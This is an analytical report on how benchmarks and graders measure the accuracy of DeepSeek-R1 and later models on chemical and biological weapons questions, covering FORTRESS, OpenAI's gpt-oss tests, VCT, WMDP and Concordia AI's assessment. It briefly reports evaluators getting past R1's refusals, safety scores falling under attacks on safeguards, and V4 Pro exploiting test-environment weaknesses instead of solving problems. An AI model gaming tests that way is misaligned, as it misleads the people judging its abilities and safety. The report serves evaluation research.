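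Inspect Evals found that the judges, particularly o3 and Gemini, sometimes refuse to judge an answer or return the wrong number of marks. Its version of the test treats these cases as abstentions and counts the result as a yes if the other two judges split. The original paper describes no rule for abstentions and does not print the judges' instructions, so nobody outside Scale AI can reproduce R1's score exactly.

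As with the HarmBench classifier, even perfect agreement between the model and people would not show that the answers were correct. Both would mark the recipe with 100 grams of salt as giving a quantity, and they could agree on every question about every recipe even if none of the recipes made an edible loaf.

### What the rubric writers knew

Knight and colleagues criticise earlier tests for counting a success even when a model's instructions would not lead to meaningful action. They meant their own questions to isolate "direct and actionable guidance" that would help an attacker beyond what other sources easily provide. If the rubrics had achieved this, FORTRESS would measure something close to actionability and even to uplift, which is how much better people do with a model than with other sources alone.

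But FORTRESS lists as a limitation that its annotators "lack the deep domain-specific knowledge of actual malicious actors", which may affect both the prompts and the interpretation of the answers. The two statements are hard to reconcile for chemistry and biology. A marker can't judge whether guidance is actionable without knowing which steps the task needs and which mistakes would ruin it. Judging whether the guidance goes beyond easily available sources also requires knowing those sources, and none of the six sample questions mentions them.

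FORTRESS calls its prompts "expert-crafted" and its rubric writers "domain experts", but much of the group's expertise was in red teaming. Their listed backgrounds include a doctor with training in chemistry, experience in biology and cancer research, and advanced knowledge of explosives, as well as degrees in classics, English literature, anthropology and journalism. The pay, $28 to $31 an hour, suggests that few were senior chemists or biologists. Knight and colleagues assigned each person a risk category but do not say who wrote the chemical and biological rubrics, so the better-qualified people may have written them.

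A rubric by a non-specialist can still be useful. Someone who has never baked can guess that a recipe should have quantities, a temperature and a time, and can check an answer for all three. But they would be unlikely to ask whether the amount of salt is sensible, or to know which missing step matters most. The sample questions roughly fit this pattern, which would explain why they cover the types of detail that any laboratory procedure has.

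Scale AI already has the material for a safer test of accuracy. Each of the 180 CBRNE prompts has a harmless counterpart, and R1 answered all 180 harmless prompts. The researchers used GPT-4o mini to check these answers, but only for refusals. Chemists and biologists could mark them for wrong quantities, missing steps and critical errors, and publish their corrections without helping anyone build a weapon. Many of the harmless prompts ask for history or general education, so only some answers would contain a procedure to check, and R1 might be more or less reliable on ordinary laboratory work than on weapons. Still, the error rate on those answers would be a better measure of R1's accuracy than its risk score is.

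## OpenAI's and SecureBio's biology tests of DeepSeek-R1

In August 2025, OpenAI published scores for R1-0528 on biology tests that experts had helped write and had also taken. R1 scored more than three times as high as the experts on long written answers about biological threats, but only about half as high on finding the fault in a failed laboratory procedure.

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI tested R1 to find out whether the release would add to what people could already do with other open models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared gpt-oss with R1-0528, two other Chinese open-weight models (Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3. They also trained a version of gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible in biology. They did not do this with R1, so its scores describe the model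 that anyone could download.

### The four tests

Gryphon Free Response is the only one of the four tests that asks openly about biological threats. Its questions call for long written answers and cover every stage of creating such a threat. OpenAI wrote the questions and detailed rubrics with Gryphon Scientific, a US consultancy that had worked with dangerous biological agents in a national security setting. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's o1-preview model marked the answers. A biosecurity expert checked its marks, and OpenAI then adjusted the rubric and the judge model. R1-0528 refused some of the questions, but OpenAI got past the refusals, so the model's score reflects what it writes when it does answer.

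Biorisk Tacit Knowledge, also written with Gryphon Scientific, is a multiple-choice test, so marking it requires only an answer key. Tacit knowledge is practical skill learned by doing, which written instructions tend to leave out. Some questions would require a person to track down the author of a research paper or know people in the field. Others are about problems that only people who have tried the procedure would know. OpenAI has not published the questions, so models are unlikely to have seen them in training.

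ProtocolQA is a test from FutureHouse, a US research organisation. Each question presents a common published laboratory protocol with a glaring error inserted, describes the bad result and asks how to fix the procedure. OpenAI turned 108 of the original multiple-choice questions into short-answer questions and uses its GPT-4o model to mark the answers. For comparison, 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience took the test.

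OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench for this study. Scientists with PhDs wrote out protocols they had used themselves and that nobody could find online. For each protocol, they wrote three questions about an experiment that fails because someone carries out a step wrongly. After other experts reviewed the material, 52 protocols remained. Twelve more PhD scientists answered one question per protocol, and the models answered the same 52 questions. OpenAI does not state who or what graded the short answers.

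A ProtocolQA question is like being given a well-known bread recipe that puts the yeast in boiling water, being told the loaf didn't rise, and being asked what to change. A TroubleshootingBench question is like being given a baker's private recipe, where the fault might be in how someone folded the dough.

Wallace and colleagues show R1-0528's scores in a chart. The expert figures in the table come from their appendix and from OpenAI's model card.

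| Test | Answer | Marking | R1-0528 | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long, written | LLM judge with rubric | 74.4% | About 20% |
| Biorisk Tacit Knowledge | Multiple choice | Answer key | 68.7% | 63% (80th percentile); 80% (consensus) |
| ProtocolQA | Short, written | GPT-4o | 23.8% | 42% (median); 54% (80th percentile or consensus) |
| TroubleshootingBench | Short, written | Not stated | 18.4% | 36.4% (80th percentile) |

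An expert at the 80th percentile scored higher than about four-fifths of the group. The consensus figure is the score the experts' most common answers would get. It can be much higher than most individual scores, because experts who know the answer all pick the same option, while those who don't know it spread their guesses.

The two fault-finding tests are short, so R1's scores on them are imprecise. If the questions are a random sample of those the writers could have asked, the 95% intervals are about 17% to 33% for ProtocolQA and 10% to 31% for TroubleshootingBench. Both intervals are below the expert figures, although those are also uncertain.

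Wallace and colleagues call gpt-oss's lead over R1 on TroubleshootingBench statistically significant, but it is only about five to seven points, or three or four questions out of 52. They calculated their confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which recalculates a score many times from random resamples of the data. They probably resampled repeated attempts at the same questions, as they did in their cybersecurity tests. Such an interval measures how much a score would change if the model retook the same test, but not how much it would change with different questions.

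### What a score of 74% on written answers means

The Gryphon score is the closest public figure to an accuracy score for R1's answers on biological weapons. OpenAI presents the test as a measure of accuracy, and people who knew the subject helped write the rubrics. It is less certain that such people helped write the FORTRESS rubrics. The Gryphon score is therefore evidence that R1-0528's answers contain much of what specialists would expect.

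It is not an error rate, because an answer can earn every mark in a rubric and still contain a wrong instruction. OpenAI keeps the rubrics private, so outsiders cannot tell whether answers earn marks only for correct details or, as in the FORTRESS samples, for any detail of the right kind. OpenAI also hasn't published how many answers the biosecurity expert read, how often the expert agreed with the judge, or whether any of those answers came from R1.

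The experts' score of about 20% is another reason for caution. If the test measured knowledge alone, R1 would know almost four times as much as the specialists, which is hard to believe of a model that trails the median scientist on ProtocolQA. Perhaps the experts wrote short answers that would work but left out items in the rubric, while R1 wrote longer answers that covered more of them. OpenAI calls the 20% approximate, and neither its model card nor the paper gives the number of experts or the time they had.

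R1's results relative to o3 also suggest that thorough writing raises scores on Gryphon Free Response. R1-0528 scored slightly higher than o3 on that test (74.4% against 72.0%), even though o3 could search the web and R1 could not. But o3 scored much higher on ProtocolQA (39.2% against 23.8%), which tests whether a model can work out why an experiment failed.

### Answers that read well and contain an error

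Wallace and colleagues draw this contrast for all the models they tested. They describe gpt-oss as very capable on long written questions and tacit knowledge, but find that models "fall far short of expert humans" at debugging protocols. For R1, this weakness matters most when an answer is fluent and nearly complete but has one bad step.

ProtocolQA tests whether a model can work out why an experiment failed, given the laboratory protocol and a description of the result. R1-0528 found the fault about a quarter of the time, even though the errors were glaring and the questions said that the experiment had failed. Someone who asks whether a procedure looks right before trying it gives the model less information.

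A wrong diagnosis can also make matters worse. If R1 misidentifies the flour as the problem, the beginner may change a good ingredient and keep using boiling water. A procedure that R1 wrote could also have more than one fault, whereas the test questions centre on a single planted error. If R1 had an independent 24% chance of finding each of two faults, it would find both about 6% of the time.

R1's checking of its own work as it reasons is therefore weak protection against errors. The model also reasons before it answers test questions, and it still missed most of the planted errors. R1's review and approval of a step may reassure the reader without making the step much more likely to be right.

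Asking R1 the same question again may not help either. When Wallace and colleagues had gpt-oss answer the tacit-knowledge questions many times and took its most common answer, its score did not improve. The experts' consensus scored 17 points higher than an expert at the 80th percentile, probably because experts make different mistakes from one another, while a model tends to repeat its own. Nobody has published the same experiment with R1, but if R1 behaves like gpt-oss, getting the same answer five times is little evidence that it is true.

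These tests don't measure how often R1 makes such errors itself. A model could reproduce a published procedure correctly and still be unable to explain why someone's attempt at it failed. People also planted the errors in the tests, and R1 may find its own mistakes easier or harder to spot.

The size of R1's shortfall depends on which experts it is compared with. On TroubleshootingBench, the only published expert figure is the 80th percentile. With 12 people in the group, that figure depends on the best two or three, and even they missed almost two-thirds of the faults. A typical expert scored lower, so R1's 18.4% may be closer to ordinary professional performance than the table suggests. ProtocolQA provides firmer evidence of a shortfall, because R1 also scored 18 points below the median scientist on that test.

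The marking could have lowered R1's scores too. A failed experiment often has several plausible explanations, and a judge with one reference answer may reject a reasonable alternative. The comparison would still be fair if OpenAI marked the scientists' answers in the same way, but OpenAI does not describe how it marked them.

### SecureBio's four tests

OpenAI also worked with SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates risks from biotechnology, on four further tests:

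- The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers the knowledge needed to work with certain pathogens. Biosecurity experts chose them for their potential use in weapons, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a newer AI model that took the same test.
- The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test has 200 questions on basic laboratory methods.
- The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) asks what has gone wrong in an experiment with viruses.
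- World-class Biology has 70 open questions that only a small number of specialists could answer, and a rubric for each.

The first three use multiple-choice questions on which more than one option can be right. Wallace and colleagues report that R1-0528 with web browsing scored, on average across the four tests, about 3 to 5 points below the most dangerous version of gpt-oss, which did about as well as o3. R1 was therefore fairly close to one of the best closed models of the time on this kind of knowledge. The differences on individual tests may be larger than the average, and the gap between two models is not a measure of how many of R1's answers were right.

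It is also uncertain which model "R1-0528 with browsing" was. To estimate what an open model could do with a browsing tool, Wallace and colleagues tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product they believed was based on R1. They cite a press report and posts by Perplexity's chief executive from January and February 2025, months before R1-0528 existed. If this product supplied the browsing results, it may have used the January version of R1, possibly with further training by Perplexity. OpenAI acknowledges that the browsing set-up for R1-0528 "introduced some uncertainty".

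Besides these question sets, SecureBio's assessment included longer design tasks and manual red-teaming. If SecureBio's staff read R1's answers during this work, it may be the closest anyone has come to an expert reading of them. But OpenAI published only a ranking, which put R1-0528 generally below the fine-tuned gpt-oss, and o3 above both in "overall reliability and depth". It did not report how many of R1's answers contained errors.

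### The Virology Capabilities Test

VCT is the best known of the four, because AI models beat human specialists on it. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, it originally had 322 questions, many with images, which its makers developed with 57 expert virologists. In *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*, Chow quotes one of the makers, Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, who explains that models were already known to be good at academic information and that the test was meant to find out whether they could also give detailed practical help. In a typical question, a researcher describes an experiment and its disappointing result and asks for the most likely cause.

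Virologists with PhDs averaged 22.1%, even though the questions came from their own declared areas. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* notes that they could also use the internet. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%.

The experts could have known a lot and still had a low average. If a question lists five statements and gives credit only for marking all five correctly, someone with a 75% chance of being right on each would get full credit about 24% of the time (0.75 to the fifth power). The average also depends on which questions are asked. Humans averaged 40% on 350 questions from an earlier version of the test.

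The only published score found for R1 itself is 38.6%, which eWeek reported in April 2025, so it must be for the January model. R1 accepts only text, so the figure presumably covers only the questions without images. It matches 39 correct answers out of 101, the number of questions in the text-only set that Wallace and colleagues used. The 95% interval would then be about 30% to 48%. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives the experts' score on a text-only set as 21.1%, so R1 probably did almost twice as well as the average virologist.

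This seems to contradict R1's poor results on ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, since all three tests are about failed experiments. The question format may explain part of the difference, because VCT lists possible causes to choose from, while OpenAI's two tests require the model to come up with the cause itself.

The form of the questions is probably only part of the explanation. In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) tested 27 models on eight sets of biology questions, including the text-only part of VCT and the original ProtocolQA. The best models beat the experts on three of the sets. The summary of those results lists the text-only virology questions but not ProtocolQA. FutureHouse wrote ProtocolQA as a multiple-choice test, so finding the error in a protocol seems to have been hard for models even with options to choose from.

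The comparison groups also differ. OpenAI compared R1 with the median or the 80th percentile of a small group, while VCT's 22.1% is an average on questions designed to be extremely difficult. The same model can therefore score better than experts on one test and worse than experts on another.

VCT leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so a high score shows that a model has knowledge that could be relevant to misuse, but not that it could guide someone through misuse. The score also doesn't show how well a novice would do with the model's help. Models have improved a great deal since, and SecureBio has tested an unreleased model that outperformed every human expert on the full test.

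### METR's review of the method

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to review its method. METR made 17 recommendations and classed six as urgent. Several of the 17 concerned ProtocolQA, the only one of four biology tests on which OpenAI's o3 had not beaten the experts. A better score on this test might therefore have moved a model into OpenAI's High capability category, meaning it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

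METR reports that an earlier version of ProtocolQA made models look better than they were, and that OpenAI fixed the problem and reran all the models. R1's score of 23.8% should therefore come from the corrected version.

METR also asked OpenAI to state clearly what would count as High capability, including which experts a model would have to beat. OpenAI replied that it had internal thresholds but did not share them. The documents on gpt-oss illustrate the problem by describing the same expert score, 54% on ProtocolQA, in two ways. Wallace and colleagues describe it as the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, while OpenAI's model card calls it the consensus of the experts. Unless the two measures happen to coincide, at least one description is wrong. R1 scored far below 54%, but the discrepancy would matter for a model that came close.

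OpenAI also consulted SecureBio and Daniel Kang, an outside researcher, and one recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept the test, saying it gave a safety signal that no other test did. That reasoning seems right for judging R1 too. Without ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, the results would consist mostly of tests on which R1 looks as good as an expert.

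METR's review does not independently confirm R1's scores. METR's task was to improve the method, and the early results it saw came from OpenAI's o4-mini, so it did not mark any of R1's answers. It also worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval for its post, though it says this did not change its conclusions.

### Conditions that favour or disadvantage R1

In the four tests in the table, gpt-oss and o3 could search the web, but R1-0528 could not. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their results underestimate R1's worst-case capabilities because it did not have the same tools and training. Browsing alone would probably not have closed the gap with the experts. It raised the score of a version of gpt-oss by about eight points on tacit knowledge, but only three on ProtocolQA and one on TroubleshootingBench. With the same gains, R1 would have scored about 27% and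 19% on the two fault-finding tests.

Further training could raise R1's scores, so they don't show the most it could do. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on protocols with planted errors and still did not bring it up to the experts' level, but nobody has published the same attempt with R1.

OpenAI also had a reason to present R1 as capable, because the better R1 and the other open models did, the easier it was to argue that gpt-oss would add little risk. The lack of browsing, however, pushed R1's scores down. OpenAI disclosed this difference in tools and published results in which R1 did badly, so there is no obvious sign that it inflated R1's scores.

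A larger problem is that most of the tests use harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks. Finding an error in an ordinary laboratory protocol probably takes many of the same skills as finding one in a dangerous procedure, but R1 may know more or less about the dangerous one. Gryphon Free Response avoids this problem because its questions are directly about threats, but its grading is the hardest to check. Wallace and colleagues also say that their comparison leaves out factors that could distinguish models, including hallucination rate. This is the most important omission for anyone who wants to know how often R1 invents a step.

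All eight tests are about biology, although OpenAI's safety framework treats biological and chemical risks as one category. They provide no evidence about R1's answers on chemical weapons, because a model may know one field much better than the other.

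## Tests of chemical knowledge by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI

Nearly all the published evidence on R1's chemistry comes from multiple-choice tests. On the best-known one, R1-0528 scored 78.9%, while two human experts scored 43.3%. The model only has to pick out a correct fact about chemical weapons or explosives, which is much easier than writing a complete method that works.

Evaluators have put more effort into biology than into chemistry. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of AI companies' safety testing, Anthropic prioritized biological risks when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ran no evaluations for chemical risk. *Mind the Chemical Gap*, from the newsletter osint4cbrne, calls the original reasoning for focusing on biology defensible, because a biological weapon can spread by itself and could kill more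 people than a chemical one. Evaluators then began using biology as an indicator for both fields, which works only while a model's abilities in the two rise together.

### What WMDP-Chemistry measures

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity (WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy). The chemistry part had 412 questions, but later testers use 408. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25% on average. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

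The test's questions are a proxy for knowledge that is too dangerous to publish. In chemistry, the writers collected questions close to the boundary of what they considered sensitive and left out anything beyond it. Even a perfect score would therefore show only that a model knows the surrounding material, and testers have to infer whether it also knows the sensitive material.

Li and colleagues checked this inference for biology by testing two models on both the public questions and 122 questions they had removed as too sensitive. Each model scored about the same on both sets, which is good evidence that the public score tracks knowledge of more dangerous facts. But the private questions were also multiple choice, both models were far smaller than R1, and the paper reports no such check for chemistry.

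In the original set of chemistry questions, 130 are about general knowledge and 78 about synthesis, while the others cover topics such as buying materials and purifying a product. Some of the questions concern explosives. A single percentage for the whole set doesn't show how well a model does on each subject.

### R1-0528's results in Shanghai

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, tested 18 models up to July 2025. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) gives five chemistry results for R1-0528, three on knowledge and two on how often the model refuses.

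| Question set | Questions | Measure | R1-0528 | Highest result of any model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Chemistry | 408 | Correct answers | 78.9% | 79.4% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| ChemBench, toxicity and safety | 675 | Correct answers | 44.9% | 47.7% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
| SciKnowEval, toxicity of molecules | 870 | Correct answers | 61.7% | 62.9% (Llama 3.3 70B) |
| SciKnowEval, harmful chemistry questions | 454 | Refusals | 18.5% | 92.7% (Llama 3.1 8B) |
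| SOSBench, chemistry | 600 | Refusals | 61.0% | 93.9% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |

R1-0528 scored within three points of the best model on all three knowledge tests. WMDP-Chemistry has 408 questions, so the 95% interval around R1-0528's score is about 75% to 83%, and the model may have been as good as any in the group. The questions had been public since March 2024, and R1's training data may have included some of them.

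The comparison with human experts is much weaker evidence. Shanghai AI Lab takes the experts' 43.3% score from a 2025 study by Dev and colleagues, in which two experts answered without outside resources. Corrected for guessing, the experts' score is about 24% and R1-0528's is about 72%. The experts may have scored low because the test is broad, and a chemist who excels in one specialty can easily forget or never learn facts from another. At work, a chemist would also look such facts up.

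Every model in the Shanghai tests beat the experts, including Qwen-2.5-7B, which has about one-hundredth as many parameters as R1 and scored 53.7%. Few people would conclude that a model that can run on a good laptop is a better weapons chemist than a trained specialist. Outscoring the experts on these tests is therefore weak evidence that R1 is better than a specialist.

The Shanghai results also support the complaint that biology is a poor substitute for chemistry. On WMDP's biology questions, R1-0528 and GPT-4o were almost level, at 86.3% and 85.5%. On the chemistry questions, GPT-4o scored 69.9%, nine points below R1-0528. Judging the models by their biology scores alone would have underestimated R1's chemistry compared with GPT-4o's. A model may not learn both fields equally well, even though they overlap. *It's time we took chem out of chem bio* gives toxins, medicines and farm chemicals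 as examples of the overlap.

### What the refusal rates add

R1-0528 refused 18.5% of the 454 harmful chemistry questions in SciKnowEval, a collection of science tests, and answered the other 370 or so. It refused 84.5% of the collection's harmful biology questions. Shanghai AI Lab concludes that models in general have weaker safeguards in chemistry.

The questions may explain part of the difference. GPT-4o refused only 10.4% of the chemistry questions and Claude Sonnet 4 refused 21.8%, although both refused more than 93% of the biology questions. Many of the chemistry questions may be ones that chemists ask for ordinary reasons, since models from several companies answered most of them.

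The 61.0% comes from SOSBench, whose chemistry requests draw on a standard that helps emergency crews identify hazardous materials. On SOSBench, R1-0528 refused more often in chemistry than in biology (50.4%), the reverse of the SciKnowEval result. It also refused more often than the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 on all four sets of harmful questions. In the earlier Llama Guard test, the original R1 had given far more harmful answers than the original V3, so results on one version's willingness to answer harmful questions don't apply to the next.

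None of these figures measures the quality of the answers R1 gave. Yet refusals count heavily in the combined safety score that Shanghai AI Lab uses to decide when a model needs closer attention. The score averages the error rates on the three knowledge tests and the two refusal rates, so a higher score means a safer model. R1-0528 averages 38.8%, below the lab's warning line of 51.3%.

R1-0528 falls below the line because it refuses too few harmful requests. The line is based on the assumption that a safe model refuses 80% of them. If R1-0528 had done so, with the same chemical knowledge, it would have scored about 55% and passed. The lab calls the line a preliminary reference and says only that it cannot rule out that most models belong in its warning zone.

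### A lower score for the original R1

AVID (2025), a public database of failures in AI systems, lists another WMDP-Chemistry result. The original R1, hosted by the company Together AI, scored 60.5%, with a standard error of 2.4 points. AVID's *Database* defines a report as one concrete occurrence with supporting evidence, so the entry records a single measurement and doesn't explain R1's performance.

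R1-0528's score is 18 points higher, a difference of about 75 questions, which is too large to plausibly be due to chance. The standard error in the AVID record is consistent with a run on all 408 questions, so the tester probably didn't use a small or unusual sample either.

The May update may have improved R1's chemistry, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The March 2025 version of V3, which lacks R1's training in reasoning, scored 77.2% in Shanghai AI Laboratory's test. R1 started from V3's base model, so it would be odd if the original R1 knew so much less. The original R1's score of 60.5% is about the same as the 59.8% of Qwen-2.5-32B, a model one-twentieth of its size.

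The set-up of the run may matter more. Both testers used the same software framework, Inspect, but Shanghai AI Lab let reasoning models write for as long as they needed. If the AVID run cut R1 off before it had chosen an option, the question would normally count as wrong. About 95 such cases would produce the entire gap, assuming that R1 was otherwise as accurate as R1-0528. This explanation is a guess that only the records of the individual answers could confirm. Until someone publishes them, the 78.9% is best applied only to the updated model, and the 60.5% is a doubtful estimate of what the original knows.

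### From the right option to a working procedure

Shanghai AI Lab concludes from the WMDP-Chemistry scores that knowledge of how to make and use chemical weapons could be readily accessible in current models, and that this lowers the barriers for people who seek them. The scores reasonably support the first claim if "knowledge" means separate facts. The second claim also assumes that a model that knows these facts can give a person a method they can follow.

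Li and colleagues had warned that a high score does not make a model unsafe, because the model may be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps a weapon requires. They wrote that a low score, however, suggests a model lacks the knowledge to help. R1-0528's score of 78.9% therefore removes one reason to doubt that its answers are useful, but it does not show that they are.

A multiple-choice question gives a model help that it doesn't get when it writes a procedure. For example, a baking question might be about how warm the water for the yeast should be, with 5, 35, 70 and 100 degrees as the options. A model can rule out the extremes and guess between the other two. The wording also shows that the water's temperature matters. When a model writes a recipe, it has to account for the temperature without a prompt and produce the figure itself.

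The best evidence for how much multiple-choice options help R1-0528 comes from biology, where it has been tested on ProtocolQA with and without them. In Shanghai AI Lab's test, it scored 76.9% on the original multiple-choice version, almost level with the experts' 79.0%. On OpenAI's version, which has no options, it scored 23.8%. Shanghai AI Lab's percentages are consistent with a test of 108 questions, the same number that OpenAI rewrote, so the two versions probably cover the same protocol errors.

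People also do worse without the answer options, but they seem to lose less. The median scientist in OpenAI's group scored 42%, 37 points below the expert score on the multiple-choice version, while R1-0528 fell by 53 points. The exact sizes of these drops are uncertain because the two groups of scientists were different and OpenAI's marking may have been strict. Still, anyone who saw only the multiple-choice result would have thought that R1 was about as good as an expert at fixing a failed experiment.

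A second biology test in the Shanghai report supports the same conclusion. In BioLP-Bench, models must find the planted mistake that would make a protocol fail, with no list of options, and a separate model marks their answers. R1-0528 scored 20.9%, compared with 38.4% for human experts. Shanghai AI Lab ran no similar test in chemistry, so its results don't show how far R1's chemistry score would fall without the options.

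The chemistry tests may also require little reasoning, although planning a procedure takes both reasoning and recall. R1-0528 scored less than two points higher than the March version of V3 on WMDP-Chemistry, three to four points higher on the other two knowledge tests, and 29 points higher on multiple-choice ProtocolQA. The gap is probably larger on ProtocolQA because it requires a model to work out the consequences of a step, while the chemistry questions mostly require recall.

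The total score is a limited measure even of memory, because it isn't broken down by subject. R1-0528 got about 86 of the 408 questions wrong, and the original set had only 78 on synthesis, so it could in principle have missed every synthesis question and still scored 78.9%. That is very unlikely, but R1 could still be much better at general chemistry than at synthesis, which matters most for a procedure.

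Shanghai AI Lab accepts much of this in its list of limitations. It says that multiple-choice questions represent real threats poorly, since a real attacker faces open-ended problems. It also cites earlier studies in which people with access to various models did not do significantly better than people with only the internet, although GPT-4 had answered 60–75% of WMDP correctly. But the lab also notes that its testers made little effort to draw out the models' best performance, so a determined user might get more from them. Justen similarly complains that most biology benchmarks measure what models know, and that several, including WMDP's biology part, have become too easy to separate good models from better ones.

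### Mistakes in ordinary chemistry

R1's answers to legitimate chemistry questions can serve as indirect evidence. ChemBench is a collection of more than 2,700 questions and answers from across chemistry, sorted by topic, difficulty and the skill they require. *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities* describes the survey of chemists that provided a human baseline.

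R1-0528 answered 55% of ChemBench's toxicity and safety questions wrongly, or about 372 of 675. It was also wrong on 38% of the SciKnowEval questions about whether a molecule is toxic. Yet it scored 78.9% on WMDP-Chemistry, so a model's score for "chemical knowledge" depends greatly on which questions the tester picks.

These scores don't measure how often R1 makes a mistake in a procedure. Someone can know how to carry out a reaction and be wrong about how poisonous the product is. The questions may also be unusually hard or the scoring strict, since no model in the Shanghai tests got even half of the ChemBench set right. Shanghai AI Lab lists no human result for either test. It assumed that experts would score 80% when it set its warning line, but it calls that figure preliminary.

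R1-0528 was wrong more often than right on the ChemBench set, which covers the sort of question a person might ask about handling a chemical safely. These errors affect how far a reader should trust R1, and a user would need to know some chemistry already to notice them.

Tests of reaction prediction and synthesis planning would come closer to the skill in question. A model would have to state what a reaction will produce, or work out a series of reactions that leads to a chosen compound. If the compounds are harmless, chemists can compare the answers with published results or run the reactions themselves, so they can establish whether a whole plan works, not just whether it looks right. But success with common compounds might not carry over to rarer ones, which appear less in a model's training data.

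### Concordia AI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek released R1's successor, V4 Pro 0813, on 13 August 2026 and commissioned Concordia AI to evaluate it, according to it-daily's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026). Concordia AI, which works on AI safety and governance in China, had already included DeepSeek in a public monitoring platform that, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, tracks chemical and biological risks among others. Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory also wrote the risk framework behind the Shanghai tests.

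DeepSeek paid for the work, but Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) says DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings and that the two sides agreed the fee in advance. Some findings are unflattering, which makes the claim of independence easier to believe. For instance, the model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when testers attacked its safeguards.

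In biology, Concordia AI found that V4 Pro beat human baselines on selected benchmarks. It says the model may reduce the knowledge needed for some tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, such as troubleshooting laboratory experiments and interpreting DNA and protein sequences. In chemistry, the model had "substantial" knowledge but was not the best model tested in either advanced reasoning or knowledge of hazardous compounds. Concordia AI compared it with an earlier V4 Pro, two other Chinese models (GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3) and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol.

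The biology finding suggests that DeepSeek's newer model, V4 Pro, is better than R1 at troubleshooting failed experiments. R1-0528 found about half as many faults in such experiments as human experts did, while Concordia AI lists this kind of troubleshooting among the tasks V4 Pro may help with. The size of the improvement depends on the benchmarks, since R1's result on ProtocolQA fell from near-expert to poor when the questions no longer came with answer options.

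To guard against inflated scores, Concordia AI checked whether test questions had leaked into the model's training data. It also searched the logs for refusals and for signs that the model had recognised a test. It found that V4 Pro had some tendency to search for answers directly or exploit weaknesses in the test environment instead of solving the problem, although it found few exact shortcuts. This matters for a knowledge test because a score obtained by looking up answers doesn't measure what the model knows.

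Concordia AI's summary lists standard benchmarks, adversarial red teaming, tests with and without extra safeguards, and these checks as its methods. The list does not include grading of written answers by chemists or biologists. The summary gives no error rate for chemical or biological answers, and its chemistry finding concerns knowledge and reasoning, not whether a procedure would work. That finding also can't be applied to R1, an older model that Concordia AI did not include in the comparison.

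## Whether graders catch the error that makes a procedure fail

If a model gets each of n necessary steps right with independent probability p, the whole procedure is right with probability pⁿ. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time would therefore get all 20 steps of a procedure right only about 36% of the time, but a grader who counts correct steps would still give it 95% on average. To get all 20 steps right 90% of the time, the model would have to get each step right about 99.5% of the time.

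Errors can also cluster, since a model that misunderstands a task may make several mistakes in one answer and none in the next. Suppose half of a model's 20-step bread recipes are perfect, and each step in the other half has a 90% chance of being right. The average step score is still 95%, but about 56% of the recipes are sound. The share of sound recipes at that score can be anywhere from 0%, if every recipe has exactly one wrong step, to 95%, if 5% of the recipes are wrong at every step and the rest are perfect.

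The formula also underestimates the chance of success when readers can repair errors or when errors in some steps don't matter. If a baker notices and fixes half of the errors, the effective p rises to 0.975, and the chance of a good loaf rises from 36% to about 60%. If only 8 of the 20 steps can ruin the loaf, the chance is about 66% even without repairs. If both are true, it is about 82%.

How many errors get repaired depends on the reader's skill. The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail, bioweapons and bad code* quotes Anthropic's finding that its Claude 4 models made "critical errors that would have prevented real-world success for many actors". That finding covers many actors but not all, so some may be skilled enough to catch the errors. To judge whether an answer would work, a grader therefore has to decide which errors are critical for which readers.

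### A strict score and a lenient one

Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink explain in *Long-Form Tasks* that the UK government's AI Security Institute gives long answers two scores. Their harmless example is a request for instructions to genetically modify a petunia to resist a pesticide. Experts write a rubric, and LLM judges apply it.

The strict score runs from 0 to 10. A judge works up through the levels and stops at the first one whose requirements the answer does not meet. A score below 5 means that the answer lacks a fundamental component and the procedure would fail. For the lenient score, a judge uses the same requirements as a checklist and awards one to four points for each one that appears anywhere in the answer.

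Two bread recipes that leave out the yeast would get the same low strict score, even if one is otherwise excellent and the other is hopeless. The lenient score separates them because it shows how much of each recipe is right. But someone who saw only the lenient score might think the excellent recipe works. The institute has also considered grading each part of a task separately and multiplying the chances of success. This is the pⁿ calculation with a different p for each part, and it also assumes that the parts succeed or fail independently.

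The judges rated 86% of the petunia answers from OpenAI's o1-preview feasible (a score of at least 5). Human experts checked a small sample of answers that the judges had rated feasible and downgraded more than 70% of them. If the same share of o1-preview's feasible answers fell below 5, only about 26% of its answers would be feasible. The true figure could be quite different, because the sample covered several models and some downgraded answers may still have scored at least 5.

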